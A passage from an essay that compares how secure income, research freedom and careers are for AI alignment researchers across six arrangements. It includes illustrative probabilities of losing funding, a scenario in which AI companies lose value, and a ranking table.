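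Virapongse suggests it would be better to fund people part-time for longer. The $100,000 that pays for one full-time year at the LTFF's typical rate would pay for two years at half-time. The researcher would need another income but wouldn't depend entirely on one funder.

Having several funders can be safer than having one employer, as long as the funders don't all stop paying at once. Suppose an employee has a 10 percent chance of losing their job this year. An independent researcher gets a third of their income from each of three funders, and each funder has a 30 percent chance of refusing to renew. If the funders' decisions are unrelated, the researcher has a 2.7 percent chance of losing all their income, but a 66 percent chance of losing at least a third of it. On average, the researcher loses 30 percent of their income, compared with 10 percent for the employee.

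Suppose there is a 10 percent chance that AI shares will crash and all three funders will refuse, and that this risk is already included in each funder's 30 percent chance of refusing. The chance of losing everything rises to about 11 percent, slightly higher than the employee's. These numbers are invented, but many alignment donors do depend on the same few companies. A researcher would therefore be safer with one grant from an AI philanthropist and a part-time contract in another industry than with three grants from AI philanthropists. Having more than one funder can still help. In the study of American laboratories, a second large grant protected staff from a funding gap almost completely.

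People who do alignment research unpaid while they apply for grants are in a more precarious position than independent grantees, because nobody has promised them any income. But a grantee whose grant ends without a renewal is immediately in the same position. Unpaid researchers who have an ordinary job are much better protected, and they have no funder to please.

### If AI companies lose most of their value

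In a sharp downturn, donors would have less to give and might delay giving it. Funders seldom take back money they have already paid, so most grantees would be safe until their grants ran out. If start dates are spread evenly through the year, funding would run out within six months for everyone on a six-month grant, half of those on twelve-month grants, and a quarter of researchers on two-year contracts, but only one in seven doctoral students with three and a half years of funding. The students and university staff would also have a better chance of finding more money, because governments pay for much of their work.

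AI company employees could lose their income even sooner than grantees. A company can start cutting jobs the week after a crash, while someone who had just received a twelve-month grant would still have almost a year's money. Safety researchers may be especially exposed if managers protect the teams that bring in revenue. But company staff are usually much better paid, so they can build up more savings to fall back on, provided they don't keep most of them in their employer's shares. Nonprofit employees would probably be paid until their organisation's reserves ran out, since its donors would be cutting back at the same time.

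Funding for government researchers depends more on politics than on share prices. In October 2026, amid growing concern about cyber attacks, the British government announced another £120M for AISI, according to The Straits Times' *Britain pledges more funding to guard against AI risks*. A crash wouldn't remove the reason for that money, because existing AI models could still find flaws in software. But a government short of tax revenue might well cut the budget. Support also varies greatly between countries. The Indian Express' *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI*, a *New York Times* report from May 2026, put AISI's backing at £360M, while its American counterpart was due to receive about $10M for the year.

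Many independents expect that they could go back to software if their funding ended. That would probably be harder in an AI downturn, because people leaving AI companies would be applying for the same jobs. Something similar happened in the winter of 2022–23, when the LTFF was short of money after FTX collapsed and Meta, Amazon and Google were laying off tens of thousands of people. The market for programmers could also shrink without a crash if AI systems took over more of their work. A researcher who could teach mathematics or return to medicine has a better fallback in both cases.

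### Income, research agenda and career

The table ranks the six arrangements from 1, the most secure, to 6. The downturn column assumes that universities and governments keep most of their funding.

| Arrangement | Income in normal times | Income in an AI downturn | Research agenda | Career |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Government institute employee | 1 | 1 | 4 | 2 |
| AI company employee | 2 | 4 | 6 | 1 |
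| Doctoral student | 3 | 2 | 1 | 4 |
| Fixed-term university researcher | 4 | 3 | 5 | 5 |
| Nonprofit employee | 5 | 5 | 3 | 3 |
| Independent grantee | 6 | 6 | 2 | 6 |

This ranking is a judgement, and jobs next to each other in it could easily swap places. For instance, a job at a nonprofit with three years of reserves would be safer than a two-year university contract, and a doctoral student whose stipend came from an AI company would lose much of their advantage in a crash.

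Independents do far better on research agenda than on income. They can choose a subject no employer wants, but they have to persuade a funder to keep paying for it every six or twelve months. Doctoral students have less freedom at the start, since they need a supervisor's agreement, but they do slightly better on agenda overall because they then usually have several years to work on their subject.

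Fixed-term university researchers mostly work on someone else's project, and those who can choose their own may feel pressure to pick a fashionable one. Science|Business' *Survey of UK researchers finds that precarious employment leads to conservative science* describes a survey of about 350 academics in British geography. One respondent said that fixed-term contracts had pushed them towards "topical" issues. An AI company can give its researchers far more computing power than any of these arrangements, but it can also move them to another project whenever its priorities change. AISI promises its staff freedom from product pressure, but ministers can still change the institute's purpose.

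Independents have the least career security, mainly because they have fewer chances to earn the references that employers rely on. Independent scholars are also often ineligible for research grants, as Virapongse notes, or lose out to applicants from well-known universities. A few independents, such as John Wentworth, have reputations that would probably make up for this.

A downturn would also change these last two rankings. With fewer funders, independents would have to fit their work more closely to what those funders wanted, and would probably fall below nonprofit employees on research agenda. AI company staff who lost their jobs would still have impressive references, but so would all the colleagues laid off with them. Government employees might then have the most secure careers, because the civil service offers staff at risk of redundancy interviews for other posts if they meet the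 minimum requirements. Government jobs may be difficult to get, though, as AISI had no technical roles open in late November 2026.
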